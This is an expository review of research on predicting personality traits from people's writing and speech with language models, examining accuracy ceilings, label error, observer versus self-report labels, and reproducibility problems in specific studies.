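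Not every accuracy can be compared with the 73 percent ceiling, because the formula assumes two groups of equal size. That is nearly true of the Essays corpus, but in the small myPersonality sample, 176 people are labeled "high" for openness and 74 are labeled "low", so a program that labeled everyone "high" would be right 70 percent of the time.

Novikov and colleagues found that some researchers test only on people with extreme scores. If only the top and bottom quarters were kept, a correlation of .40 would give an accuracy of about 70 percent, instead of 63 percent with everyone included, and a program that measured the trait perfectly would reach about 85 percent. Other papers define "accuracy" as 1 minus the average size of the error, which can be above .90 for a program that guesses the average for everybody.

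### A text score that nearly matched its questionnaire

Researchers have come much closer to the ceiling when they asked people to write about the thing the questionnaire measures. Kjell, Sikström and colleagues (2022), in *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures*, studied 608 Americans who had answered two questions in their own words: "Overall in your life, are you in harmony or not?" and the same question about being satisfied. Participants gave ten descriptive words and a short text for each question, then filled in two five-item rating scales, one for harmony in life and one for satisfaction with life.

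Kjell and colleagues turned the answers into numbers with the language model BERT and trained a regression to predict the scale scores. For people outside the training data, the predictions correlated .85 with the harmony scale and .80 with the satisfaction scale. Reliability estimates for the two scales ranged from .71 to .84, and they concluded that their method was approaching the theoretical upper limit.

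The limit is higher than that, because a measure with no error of its own could correlate with the scale at up to the square root of the scale's reliability. For reliabilities of .71 to .84, that limit is .84 to .92. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) sets the ceiling the same way for programs that predict how authentic an image looks to people.

Some of the reliability estimates are also too low for this purpose. One is the average correlation between single items, which is .76 for the harmony scale. The total of five such items has a higher reliability, 5 × .76 / (1 + 4 × .76) = .94. Other estimates come from people who took the scale again at a later date, when their well-being may really have changed. In this study people wrote their answers and filled in the scales in one sitting, so their mood would have affected both. A model can therefore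 predict from the text the same-day error that Henry, Wood and colleagues treat as a separate part. The ceiling could be as high as √.94 = .97, and a correlation of .85 leaves about 28 percent of the variance in the harmony scores unexplained.

The result is still impressive, because it shows that a language model can recover, from a few words and sentences, most of what a rating scale records. The much lower correlations for personality therefore can't be explained by a general inability of programs to interpret people's descriptions of themselves. Everyone in this study was writing about their well-being, whereas a student who writes down whatever comes to mind for 20 minutes may hardly mention anything relevant to conscientiousness.

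But the result doesn't show that either measure is accurate. The same person answered nearly the same question twice within a few minutes, and would have brought the same biases to both answers. In the label equation, text written this way contains B as well as T, and the ceiling is closer to .92 than to .67.

This matters less for well-being than for personality. Whether people are satisfied with their lives depends largely on how they see them, so they have much less room to be wrong about that than about whether they are hard-working.

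The scores predicted from text were also less distinct from each other than the scale scores were, correlating .96 rather than .85. The program could predict the difference between a person's two scale scores to some extent (.34), but it mostly seems to have learned how well people thought their lives were going in general.

Kjell and colleagues say that self-reports are not objective truth and that they did not test which of the two measures is more valid. They mention an earlier study in which text scores for harmony correlated .18 with how cooperatively people behaved, while the rating scale showed no significant correlation. This is weak evidence, since .18 explains only about 3 percent of the variance and the difference between the two correlations may be due to chance. But comparing both measures with behavior could in principle show that a text score is better than the questionnaire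 used to train it.

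## How well text predicts questionnaire scores

Big Five scores predicted from people's writing or speech about everyday topics usually correlate with their questionnaire scores at between .25 and .50, which leaves at least three-quarters of the variance in questionnaire scores unexplained. Errors in the questionnaire scores account for part of this gap. The rest comes from texts that contain little evidence of the trait and from programs that fail to detect the evidence present.

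### The state of the field in 2021

In 2021, Moreno and others published a meta-analysis of studies whose methods ranged from simple regression to neural networks. The combined correlations between writing and self-ratings ran from .26 for agreeableness and neuroticism to .30 for openness, as reported in *A discourse on the use of machine learning (ML) in personality psychology* (Schreiber, Jenny and colleagues, 2025).

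In the same year, Novikov and colleagues looked for the best credible results instead of the average. They set aside studies that did not clearly separate training from testing. They converted the other results to correlations by simulating 10 million people at each possible level of correlation and noting the accuracy it would produce. Some of the 24 remaining studies used photographs or phone records instead of text. The highest credible correlations across the 24 were .42 to .48, depending on the trait. These were the best results anyone had credibly achieved by then, not a limit on what is possible, although Novikov and colleagues call them upper limits.

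A few papers reported much stronger results. One reported perfect classification for three traits, which is hard to believe because people who retake the same questionnaire don't get identical scores.

Novikov and colleagues point out that two different Big Five questionnaires usually correlate at .6 to .9 for the same trait, well above any credible correlation for predictions from text. They conclude that we can't readily treat the predictions as estimates of the original traits. This comparison is somewhat unfair to text, because two questionnaires filled in by the same person share that person's bias. Reports by other people are a fairer comparison, and they correlate with NEO domain scores at about .56 on average. The best correlations for text are also below that, but by a much smaller margin.

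A text score and a questionnaire score that correlate at about .50 can also have very different correlations with other variables. In the worst case that Novikov and colleagues simulated, one would correlate .50 with an outcome and the other −.50. This could happen only if the outcome depended on the difference between the two scores, such as a measure of how far people overrate themselves. In real data, the two correlations usually differ much less.

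Their evidence on other properties of predicted traits is thin:

- **Stability.** They say that predicted traits are less stable over time than questionnaire scores, but the only study they found with a proper retest used recordings of brain activity. Researchers could easily test text scores for stability, since scoring a second text by the same person requires no new questionnaire.
- **Dimensionality.** Calefato and others applied an existing text tool to software developers and found that two underlying dimensions accounted for 72 percent of the variation in the five trait scores. Two other studies found that predicted traits correlated with one another more strongly than the questionnaire scores did, but both used photographs.
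- **Transfer to new kinds of text.** An and Levitan trained one program on Facebook posts and another on transcribed speech. When they swapped the test sets, accuracy fell from 67 to 60 percent and from 61 to 53 percent. With equal classes, that is like correlations falling from .51 to .31 and from .34 to .09. Akrami and others trained a program on forum posts, and on two other text datasets it did worse than guessing the average. However, their labels had also changed, from strangers' ratings to self-reports.

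### Life stories labelled with the NEO

The most direct test with NEO labels is a St. Louis study, *Language-Based AI Modeling of Personality Traits and Pathology from Life Narrative Interviews* (Oltmanns, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025). It used interviews in which 1,409 older adults, who had also filled in the NEO PI-R, talked about their lives for about 20 minutes on average. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, by training it further on these interviews to predict the NEO scores. Its predictions for people outside the training data correlated above .40 with their scores, similar to the best credible results of 2021.

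Two follow-up papers, written partly by the same people, give results for each trait. *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives* (Hussain, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed to handle long interviews and show which passages mattered. RoBERTa can process only about 400 words at a time, and the transcripts average about 2,500, so the researchers split each transcript into overlapping windows. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the windows and then froze it. A second, smaller network processed RoBERTa's outputs in order, weighted each window, and predicted the trait.

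In *FACET*, Arumugam, Parekh and colleagues (2026) used 1,332 of the interviews. They combined a larger language model, without fine-tuning it, with 75 features, mostly counts of different kinds of words, such as pronouns or words for fear. They trained their program to tell high from low scorers on each facet and, at the same time, to combine the six facets into a domain score. They also tested a much simpler program that used only the 75 features.

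The table gives each program's R² for people it was not trained on.

| Trait | RoBERTa alone (Hussain) | RoBERTa plus second network (Hussain) | FACET program (Arumugam) | 75 simple features (Arumugam) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .19 | .30 | .33 | .13 |
| Conscientiousness | .02 | .30 | .18 | .10 |
| Extraversion | .12 | .50 | .15 | .16 |
| Agreeableness | .04 | .43 | .07 | .04 |
| Neuroticism | .19 | .52 | .01 | .03 |

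The FACET results, expressed as correlations, are .60 for openness, .43 for conscientiousness, .40 for extraversion, .27 for agreeableness and .15 for neuroticism.

Neuroticism is the easiest trait to predict in one of the two papers and nearly impossible to predict in the other, although both use the same interviews and questionnaire. Chance can't explain this, since a program with a true correlation of .72 (the square root of .52) would almost never show a correlation of .15 on 266 people. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from fine-tuning, or from the number of test sets, since they used one and Hussain and colleagues averaged over five.

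Fine-tuning may explain why RoBERTa alone reached .19, but not the increase to .52, because the second network only recombines the output of a frozen RoBERTa. When Hussain and colleagues replaced that network with one that averaged the windows, R² was .15. It was .18 with another type of network that also used the order of the windows.

The high figures call for caution for other reasons too. If the trait accounts for about 56 percent of the variance in a NEO domain score, a program with an R² of .52 must have measured neuroticism almost perfectly from 20 minutes of talk, or else picked up a good deal of people's self-image. Some of the paper's numbers also can't be right. For one comparison model, it lists a squared error of 1.90 for extraversion and an R² of .01, but on standardised scores that error means an R² of about −.90. An earlier version of the paper, *Personality Prediction from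 Life Stories using Language Models* (Hussain, Ma and colleagues, 2025), gives .90 and .10 for the same model. It also lists a highest conscientiousness score of 241.5, when the NEO's maximum is 192.

Hussain and colleagues never tested a program on an interview it had been trained on, so there is no obvious leakage. But until someone reproduces the figures in the second column, the other columns are a safer guide to what these interviews reveal.

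The FACET results for single facets show that accuracy varies within a domain. Arumugam and colleagues measured how often the program would rank a high scorer above a low scorer, where guessing would give 50 percent. The figure was 74 percent for the values facet of openness, 73 percent for the competence facet of conscientiousness and 71 percent for trust, but only 56 percent for modesty. Trust and modesty both belong to agreeableness, so an overall figure for agreeableness hides the difference between them.

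*Black and White Older Adults and Language-Based AI Modeling of Personality* reports that some results differed significantly between Black and White participants, even though all the participants were between 55 and 64 and came from one area.

### What the trained models respond to

A program's predictions could correlate at .40 with extraversion scores because the program detects how extraverted people talk, or because it relies on something that merely accompanies high scores in one dataset. To find out which, researchers have examined the words and passages that most influence the predictions.

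Hussain and colleagues examined two people with very high predicted scores for each trait. The text windows with the most weight seemed sensible, covering photography and blogging for openness, long relationships and gratitude for agreeableness, and job loss and isolation for neuroticism. Deleting the top window lowered most predictions, by 6 to 80 percent. One neuroticism prediction rose because the deleted passage was about getting over a loss.

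Ten examples are not many, and the topics the program relied on overall are less reassuring. It linked conscientiousness to words like "department", "director" and "specifications", and neuroticism to drug use, veterans' rehabilitation and medical hardship. These are mostly facts about people's circumstances. Conscientious people may well be more likely to become directors, but a program that relies on job titles will overrate a careless director and underrate a careful cleaner. It would also be nearly useless in a company where everyone has the same job.

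Saeteros, Gallardo-Pujol and Ortiz-Martínez (2025), in *Text speaks louder*, fine-tuned RoBERTa and a similar model, BERT, on the Essays corpus and on forum posts labelled with Myers-Briggs types. They then applied Integrated Gradients, which moves from a blank input to the real text in small steps and adds up how much each word changes the prediction along the way.

For the essays, many of the influential words made sense. *AI’s personality-reading powers aren’t always what they seem, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) lists "music" for openness, "family" for agreeableness, and "sorority" and "fun" for extraversion. The word "hate" counted towards agreeableness, which puzzled the researchers until they read it in context. One student, for example, hated it when their parents had to put up money for them.

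Accuracy was higher for the forum posts than for the essays, mainly because people had mentioned their own personality types in the posts. When the researchers masked the type names, performance dropped sharply, and the most influential words often had nothing to do with personality theory. Many influential words in both datasets were about college life. "Sorority" may be a good sign of extraversion among American students, but it won't help predict extraversion in retired people.

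It is easy to find a reason why a word fits a trait once the program has picked it. If "hate" had counted against agreeableness, that would have seemed even more natural. Lynn and colleagues avoided this problem by asking two personality researchers to pick out revealing passages themselves. According to Novikov and colleagues, the experts' choices matched the model's for openness and agreeableness, but no better than chance for the other three traits. This comparison can't show whether the model found real signs of extraversion that experts overlook or relied on quirks of the dataset.

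### A study that found almost nothing

Schreiber and colleagues used data from 624 people on a Swiss career-counselling website who had answered a 180-item IPIP questionnaire that measures the same domains as the NEO. Of these, 80 had completed a workbook about their career story, and 586 had chosen a picture that appealed to them, made up a story about it and written down their reflections. The German texts were short, averaging 364 words for the career stories and 198 for the picture stories.

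The programs were also simple. Some used the frequencies of words and word pairs, with more weight on rare ones. Others used 15 to 20 topics that an algorithm had found in the texts. Most also used the writer's age, gender and education. A set of ten small decision trees then predicted each trait. Almost none of the programs did significantly better than predicting the median score for everyone. The topic-based version's predictions had the following correlations with the questionnaire scores:

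| Trait | Career stories (80 people) | Picture stories (586 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | −.12 | .19 |
| Extraversion | −.07 | .05 |
| Openness | .13 | −.01 |
| Agreeableness | .51 | .12 |
| Conscientiousness | −.23 | −.01 |
| Average | .04 | .07 |

Despite the .51 for agreeableness, those predictions were only slightly more accurate than always guessing the median. Their average error was 8.3 percent of the mean score, compared with 8.5 percent for the median guess.

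Schreiber and colleagues' main explanation draws on the psychologist Dan McAdams, who divides personality into three layers. Traits are broad tendencies that hold across situations. Characteristic adaptations, such as motives and goals, depend on a person's situation and stage of life. The life narrative is the story people tell to make sense of their past and future. Two equally extraverted managers could tell very different stories, one about rising to the top and one about neglecting their own needs to get there. McAdams and others wrote in 2004 that there is "no reason to expect strong symmetry and consistency" across the layers. If they are right, a life story is a poor proxy for a trait score, no matter how good the program analyzing it is.

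There is some evidence for this explanation. When people trained in the method coded life stories for themes such as taking charge of events or closeness to others, the themes correlated at most .26 with traits. That is a reason not to expect a correlation of .70, but it doesn't explain one of .04. The St. Louis interviews were also life stories, and 75 simple features accounted for 10 to 16 percent of the differences in three of the five traits. The explanation also doesn't cover the picture stories, which made up most of the data and which Schreiber and colleagues don't consider life narratives.

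Small samples and weak models better explain the negligible correlations for the career stories. The programs trained on about 64 people at a time, and some had around 20,000 word features to choose from. Hundreds of those features will match the scores by chance, and the program can't tell them from the useful ones. Schreiber and colleagues doubt that more data would have helped, because the relationships they found were negligible. But a program trained on too few examples to learn anything will also produce negligible correlations, so their result doesn't rule out that more data would have helped.

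The picture stories are stronger evidence because there were 586 of them. They suggest that simple programs can predict very little about a writer's personality from 200 words about a picture.

### Length, topic and prompt

A text is a sample of how someone talks or writes, and small samples are unreliable. Suppose a program scores two separate 200-word texts by each of many people, and the two sets of scores correlate .30. By the formula used earlier for questionnaire items, scores based on 2,000 words would have a reliability of 10 × .30 / (1 + 9 × .30) = .81. If the scores from 200 words correlated .20 with the questionnaire, those from 2,000 words would correlate about .20 × √(.81 / .30) = .33. With 20,000 words, the correlation would rise only to .36, because 2,000 words would already give a reliable measure of what the program can detect in this kind of text.

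Hussain and colleagues found a similar pattern, although the size of their R² values is doubtful. R² for extraversion was .35 for interviews under 1,500 words, .59 for medium-length ones and .62 for those over 3,500 words. For the other four traits, R² was highest in the medium-length group.

Longer texts don't help predict a trait if their content doesn't reflect it. A participant in Schreiber and colleagues' study wrote about standing on a mountain after a hard climb, proud of having persevered. This could be a sign of conscientiousness or just a description of a picture of a mountain. If everyone who picks that picture writes about perseverance, the text shows which picture they liked, not how conscientious they are, and perfect conscientiousness labels would not change this.

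The questions people answer also matter. Fan and others had a chatbot ask people questions such as what they were passionate about and what their greatest talent was. According to Schreiber and colleagues, the resulting text scores correlated with self-ratings at .38 for neuroticism and up to .57 for openness. Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026) found in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* that prompts designed to bring out a particular trait work better than generic ones.

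However, part of this gain may come from self-image, since people asked about their greatest talent describe themselves much as they do in a questionnaire. A story about Maya's last holiday might predict her questionnaire scores less well but contain better evidence of how outgoing she is.

### How much of the shortfall comes from the label

For the St. Louis result, we can roughly estimate how much of the unexplained variance comes from errors in the questionnaire scores. If the trait accounts for 56 percent of the variance in a NEO domain score, the other 44 percent is error that even a program that measured the trait perfectly could not predict. A program whose predictions correlate .40 with the score explains 16 percent. The remaining 40 percent is unexplained because the interview doesn't show the trait or the program doesn't detect it. If the trait accounts for only 45 percent of the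 variance, error in the score rises to 55 percent, and the part lost through the text and program together falls to 29 percent.

On either assumption, label error accounts for much, but not all, of the problem. With the 56 percent figure, a program that had learned none of the bias would correlate .40 / √.56 = .53 with the trait itself, leaving 71 percent of the variance in the trait unexplained.

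The results for neuroticism also suggest that the text matters. People probably report their own neuroticism more accurately than their other Big Five traits, so if bad labels were the main obstacle, programs should predict it best. Instead, it tied for last in the 2021 meta-analysis and came last by a wide margin in the FACET results. People asked to tell their life story in chapters may talk about jobs, marriages and moves without mentioning how often they worry. The high figure from Hussain and colleagues would weaken this argument if others could reproduce it.

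Collecting more labels doesn't seem to close the gap either. Dai and others trained a model on more than 58,000 interview responses, and it reached a correlation of .37, according to *Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026).

Wigler and colleagues tested how well a language model could recover questionnaire scores from text based on the questionnaire results. They started with 290 real people's results on a 60-item test of six traits. One language model turned each person's results into a description of about 1,000 words, a second played that person in a life-story interview, and a third read only the interview and filled in the test. The third model's scores correlated .75 on average with the real people's scores, ranging from .68 for conscientiousness to .83 for extraversion. When it read the description instead, the correlation was .88.

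Language models can therefore recover a personality profile from a life story written to express it. Personality was easier to infer from these stories than from real ones, because the model that wrote them had been told what sort of person to portray and probably relied on the same associations between traits and behaviour as the model that scored them. Real people have no such instructions, and much of what they say in a life story is about things that happened to them.

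The .75 also doesn't show whether the questionnaire scores were right. The first model worked from people's answers, so someone who wrongly believed they were hard-working became a hard-working character, and the third model correctly scored that character as hard-working.

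## Labels from observers and human annotators

Programs predict other people's impressions of a person much better than they predict the person's own questionnaire scores. Researchers who distrust self-reports have therefore tried replacing them with ratings from observers who have seen a sample of the person's behaviour, such as an interview, or labels from annotators who have only read the text. Both groups are strangers to the person, so they may be much less accurate than the friends and relatives whose judgments psychologists have checked against recorded behaviour.

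*The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (Koutsoumpis et al., 2022) is the largest comparison of self-reports and observer ratings, a meta-analysis of 31 samples with 85,724 people. It related the Big Five to 52 categories from LIWC, a program that counts words in categories such as swearing, family and negative emotion. On average, the categories explained 5.1 percent of the variance in self-reported traits and 38.5 percent of the variance in observer-rated ones. Only 20 of the 260 possible links between a category and a trait held for both self-reports and observer ratings.

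| Word category | Trait | Correlation with self-report | Correlation with observer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swear words | Agreeableness | −.10 | −.39 |
| "I", "me" and "my" | Neuroticism | .10 | .29 |
| Leisure words | Openness | −.03 | .17 |
| Total number of words | Extraversion | .03 | .31 |

People who swear a lot describe themselves as slightly less agreeable, but observers treat swearing as a much stronger sign of low agreeableness. Observers also rate people who use more words as more extraverted, although those people rate themselves hardly any higher on extraversion.

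The observer figures are much less certain than the self-report ones because they come from five studies instead of 25. They also depend heavily on statistical choices, as the supplement to Koutsoumpis and colleagues shows. Without a correction for unreliable personality scores, the averages are 3.8 percent for self-reports and 24.2 percent for observer reports. Adding some overlapping broad word categories raises the observer average from 38.5 to 48.0 percent, and the observer figure for agreeableness from 39 to 64 percent, but barely changes the self-report average. The observer estimates are so unstable that they probably reflect some chance patterns. The count of 20 shared links is also uncertain, since five studies are too few to detect weak links. But even without the correction, the observer average is more than six times the self-report average, and studies with a very different design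 have also found a gap.

### The same program trained on both labels

Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, trained the same kind of model on self-reports and on observer ratings of the same people. They collected 1,073 videos of mock job interviews from three samples, which answered different questions. The interviewees filled in a Big Five questionnaire, and raters watched the videos and judged them on the same traits. The researchers measured the interviewees' words, voices and facial movements, and fitted a regression that gives little or no weight to unhelpful features. They also applied the trained models to 99 people who had been interviewed twice.

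| Average correlation | Trained on self-reports | Trained on interviewers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| With the same kind of label, new people from the same sample | .12 | .40 |
| With the same kind of label, people from another sample | .07 | .37 |
| Between one person's two interviews | .46 | .50 |

The similar retest correlations are misleading because the programs trained on self-reports gave fairly repeatable scores but learned something different from each sample. The researchers compared programs trained on different samples, using one to score the first interview and the other to score the second. The extraversion scores correlated .66 for programs trained on interviewers' ratings and .02 for those trained on self-reports.

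Small samples may partly explain the poor results for self-reports. No sample had more than 382 usable self-reports, and a weak signal takes more people to learn than a strong one. Hickman and colleagues mention that earlier language models, which Park and others trained on nearly 70,000 self-reports, reached an average correlation of .38. That is about as high as the correlation for the programs trained on interviewers' ratings, although the texts were different.

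Neuroticism was an exception. The two kinds of program predicted their own labels about equally well within a sample (.21 for self-reports and .27 for interviewers' ratings, a difference that could be chance). Scores from the self-report programs were also far more repeatable than scores from the interviewer-rating programs (.76 against .23). This fits Vazire's argument that others can't easily see how anxious someone is.

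These results can't be applied directly to text because the programs and raters had access to voices and faces. Words carried only 34 percent of the weight in the extraversion programs, compared with 54 percent for conscientiousness and more than 80 percent for the other three traits. In *Choosing a "Source of Truth"*, Auer (2022) found a similar gap for conscientiousness using interview transcripts, with language-based programs predicting interviewers' ratings much better than they predicted self-ratings.

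Auer also found that the scores took on the psychometric properties of whichever ratings the program was trained on, which the dissertation calls a proxy effect. For example, if interviewers tend to give the same people high marks for both diligence and calmness, we would expect a program trained on their ratings to do the same. The scores' properties only partly matched those of the ratings, so developers can't assume that a program is as reliable or valid as its labels and have to test its scores separately.

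A later video study, *Beyond traditional interviews* (2024), asked 710 people questions designed to bring out extraversion and conscientiousness. Its program explained 32 percent of the variance in observers' ratings of these traits (a correlation of about .57) and 12 percent of the variance in self-reports (about .35). Questions relevant to the trait improved prediction.

The highest figure comes from written answers. Chawota and colleagues trained programs to predict direct ratings of people's narratives and reached an average correlation of .83, explaining about 69 percent of the variance in those ratings. More advanced and more customised programs also agreed better with self-reports. The researchers attributed the advantage of trait-specific prompts to answers that contained more passages relevant to the trait.

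Self-reports are harder to predict partly because a person filling in a questionnaire can draw on years of experience that isn't in the text. Someone who rates a narrative has only the narrative to go on, so a program that reads it has the same information as the rater.

### How well readers recover self-reports

Human readers face the same difficulty as programs. *Perceptions of personality in text-based media and OSN* (Tskhay and Rule, 2014) pooled 30 studies in which strangers judged people from their writing or their online social network (OSN) profiles. The table gives the results for the studies that used writing alone (eight or nine, depending on the trait), converted to ordinary correlations. Consensus is the correlation between one reader's ratings and those of other readers, and accuracy is the correlation between readers' ratings and the writers' questionnaire scores.

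| Trait | Consensus | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .29 | .32 |
| Conscientiousness | .25 | .11 |
| Openness | .21 | .07 |
| Neuroticism | .21 | .07 |
| Agreeableness | .25 | .03 |

Only the accuracy figures for extraversion and conscientiousness differ significantly from zero, and the extraversion figure is very imprecise, with a plausible range of .01 to .57. Among individual studies, Tskhay and Rule cite Holleran and Mehl (2008), who had people read stream-of-thought essays, as an example of accuracy above chance. They cite Küfner and others (2010), who used stories, among the studies that found no significant accuracy for some traits.

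A consensus of .25 is the reliability of a single reader. By the formula used earlier for questionnaire items, the average of ten such readers has a reliability of 10 × .25 / (1 + 9 × .25) = .77, which most researchers would accept for a label. For agreeableness, however, that average would be almost unrelated to how the writers had described themselves. Readers evidently share ideas about how kind people write, but those ideas have little to do with how people who call themselves kind actually write.

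Errors in self-reports can't easily explain all of this. Some of the studies had also collected informant reports, and for those Tskhay and Rule combined these with the self-reports. If readers had been noticing traits that the writers' friends see but the writers themselves don't, adding the friends' reports should have helped.

Trained raters can do better with more suitable material. In *AVI-Personality*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) recruited 646 people for a mock application to a management traineeship. They trained 12 raters for nine hours, and at least three judged each person on scales that describe concrete behaviour for each level. Some interview questions targeted a particular trait, such as "How do you usually behave when you enter a new team?" for extraversion. With those questions, the average observer rating correlated with self-reports at .42 for extraversion, .41 for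 conscientiousness and .25 for agreeableness.

Annotators agree only moderately even when they judge single statements rather than a whole personality. Gjurković had students judge statements that might reveal a trait, and pairs of students agreed 71 percent of the time. Their agreement was .57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Relabelling Myers-Briggs users

*Can Large Language Models Understand You Better?* introduces MBTIBench, a dataset that attempts to correct self-declared labels by having annotators read users' posts. It covers 286 users from three collections of Myers-Briggs types (Kaggle, PANDORA and a Twitter dataset), with about six users of each type from each collection. Sentences that gave the type away were removed first. The paper reports that this label leakage affected 31.2 percent of the Kaggle data, 16.6 percent of PANDORA and 0.6 percent of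 the Twitter data. Some leaks were indirect, as when a user had posted their Big Five scores.

Three annotators with degrees in English then read each user's posts, following guidelines that psychology PhD students had helped to write. They chose one of four labels for each of the four dimensions. For extraversion and introversion, the labels were E+, E−, I− and I+. Before starting, the annotators practised until they agreed well enough. Afterwards, the researchers sent back the labels they found unreasonable, fewer than 15 percent of the total, to be redone.

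The method combines each user's three labels into a soft label, a number from 0 to 1 that replaces the usual either-or type. It starts by taking the middle label of the three as a provisional answer. It uses these answers to estimate how often each annotator gives each label to extraverts and to introverts, then recalculates the probability that each user is an extravert from those rates. It repeats the last two steps until the probabilities stop changing. A user whom all three annotators labelled E+ gets a soft label of 1.0, and one with the labels I−, E− and I− gets .33.

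Soft labels avoid the worst feature of a median split, but a value near the middle is ambiguous. The plus and minus signs could express either how strongly a trait showed in the posts or how confident the annotator was, so .5 might describe someone who is moderately outgoing or someone whose posts reveal very little. The researchers found more soft labels in the middle than at the extremes and concluded that most people have moderate personalities. They may be right, but uninformative posts would produce the same pattern.

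Incorrect self-declared labels, meaning those that differed from the annotators' verdict, made up 29.58 percent of the data.

### When reader and writer disagree

Some of these users probably did have the wrong label, since people can display a type on a forum without having taken a test. But the annotators also often disagreed with one another. Each of them matched the combined verdict on introversion and extraversion about 87 percent of the time. With three annotators and two options, this means they split two to one on about 38 percent of users, and any two of them disagreed on about 26 percent. If the 29.58 percent also counts single letters, as seems likely, the users differed from the verdict only slightly more often than one annotator differed from another. That much disagreement doesn't show that the users were wrong about their own personalities.

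In all three datasets, the annotators relabelled more introverts as extraverts than the reverse. On Twitter, a sample evenly divided by self-declared type became 55 extraverts and 41 introverts. The researchers suggest that social media encourages extraverted behaviour. That is plausible, but it would mean that the annotators were judging how people behave on social media, and could mistake an introvert who chats happily online but avoids parties for an extravert.

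Annotators moved Twitter users' labels towards "feeling" and those of PANDORA's Reddit users towards "thinking". The researchers attributed this difference to emotional content on Twitter and in-depth discussion on Reddit. If so, the same person could receive different labels for their tweets and their Reddit comments. Both labels might describe the text fairly, but at most one could be right about the person's type.

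One of the published examples shows how hard the task is. A user writes of having often wished to be more extraverted or outgoing, a clear statement of introversion, but one of the three annotators chose extraversion.

When readers disagree with a writer's self-report, we can't tell from that alone whether the text or the self-report is closer to the trait. Strangers found Maya's blog reserved, for example, but she called herself outgoing. Another hundred readers would give a more precise estimate of the impression her blog makes, but we still wouldn't know how she behaves at work.

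### Is the more predictable label the better one?

Zhang and colleagues chose observer ratings as the ground truth for their benchmark partly because these ratings capture outward expressions of personality, which are the main signals a program can use to predict a label. This reasoning is sound if the program is supposed to predict impressions.

The fact that a label can be predicted from text does not show that it measures the trait well. The number of commas in an essay can be predicted perfectly from the essay, but nobody would use it as a personality label. Observers and programs use the same cues, so a program can reproduce observers' mistakes as easily as their correct judgments. If readers judged agreeableness only by swearing, a program that counted swear words would match their labels almost perfectly, even though swearing correlates only −.10 with self-reported agreeableness in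 the meta-analysis by Koutsoumpis and colleagues.

Suppose annotator labels correlate .30 with the trait, and a program trained on them makes predictions that correlate .83 with the labels. If the predictions contain no information about the trait beyond what is in the labels, they correlate .83 × .30 = .25 with the trait. The program in the earlier example correlated only .40 with self-reports, but it had learned none of the writers' biases and correlated .60 with the trait, more than twice as high. If the annotators were very perceptive, the program trained on their labels could be the better one, so we can't choose between the programs by how well they correlate with their labels.

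Annotator labels are also limited to what the text shows and what the reader assumes, while self-reports add information from the rest of the writer's life. With enough data, a program trained on self-reports can discover signs that readers don't know about, and this seems to happen in practice. In the 2021 meta-analysis, programs' predictions correlated between .26 and .30 with self-ratings, depending on the trait, while readers' ratings correlated at .11 or less for every trait except extraversion. The texts differed, and some of what the programs found may have been self-image, but writing clearly contains information about self-reports that readers miss.

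Nor do readers escape the writer's self-image entirely. If Maya's blog insisted that she was a people person, some readers would believe it.

Stereotypes can also distort observers' ratings. When raters in Zhang and colleagues' study heard only answers to generic questions, such as one about strengths and weaknesses, education accounted for about 5 percent of the variance in their conscientiousness ratings after controlling for age, gender and ethnicity, but none of the variance in self-reported conscientiousness. The raters may have mistaken an educated way of speaking for diligence. Alternatively, educated people may really be more conscientious but compare themselves with equally diligent colleagues, which would hide the difference in self-reports. The stereotype explanation seems more likely, because education accounted for less than 1 percent of the variance when raters heard answers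 to a question about organisation at work.

*Beyond traditional interviews* found that its program often amplified gender differences in favour of women. Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that their programs may have transferred well between samples because raters everywhere share stereotypes about appearance and assumptions about what behaviour means.

Research on emotion suggests that outsiders' labels are a poor substitute for self-reports of inner states. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested programs trained on outsiders' labels against speakers' own reports of their feelings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the programs scored about .3 for how pleasant the feeling was and about 0 for how energised the speaker felt. Agreement on pleasantness rose to between .6 and .8 when people talked about something personally significant.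 Outsiders' labels for neuroticism probably have the same weakness.

### What the ratings predict

A better argument for observer labels than their predictability is that they predict other things. In Zhang and colleagues' study, observers' personality ratings explained 18 to 27 percent of the variance in recruiters' ratings of candidates' integrity, collegiality and other job-related competencies, while self-reports explained 3 to 11 percent. But the recruiters and observers judged the same interviews. A candidate who came across as warm and fluent would have impressed both groups, so the comparison mainly shows that people who watch the same videos form similar impressions.

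Grades and test scores are a fairer criterion because they don't depend on the interview. Hickman and colleagues collected them from the students in two of their samples. The table shows their correlations with three measures of conscientiousness. The first two columns each give one correlation per sample, and the last gives the range over four combinations of program and sample.

| Outcome | Self-rating | Interviewers' rating | Program trained on interviewers' ratings |
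|---|---|---|---|
| High school grades | .22, .25 | .09, .10 | .09 to .21 |
| College grades | .08, .20 | .15, .19 | −.05 to .11 |
| SAT verbal | −.01, .06 | .17, .19 | .10 to .19 |
| SAT maths | −.02, .00 | .24, .08 | −.05 to .02 |
| ACT | .05, .15 | .17, .23 | .09 to .22 |

The programs' scores evidently reflect more than noise or unfounded stereotypes, because they predicted outcomes that the raters knew nothing about, in people who were not in the training data and had answered different questions. In one sample, the programs' scores for all five traits together explained 2 to 3 percent of the variance in high school grades and 6 to 7 percent in SAT maths scores beyond what the self-reports and interviewers' ratings explained.

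But the pattern raises doubts about what the conscientiousness ratings measure. Conscientiousness should show up mainly in school grades, which reward steady work, and less in admission tests such as the SAT and ACT, which depend more on ability. Self-ratings fit this expectation well. Compared with self-ratings, interviewers' ratings predicted high school grades less well and nearly all the test scores better, which suggests that interviewers partly mistook cleverness for diligence. The programs trained on interviewers' ratings gave higher conscientiousness scores to people who talked more and used longer words, which could easily reproduce the same mistake.

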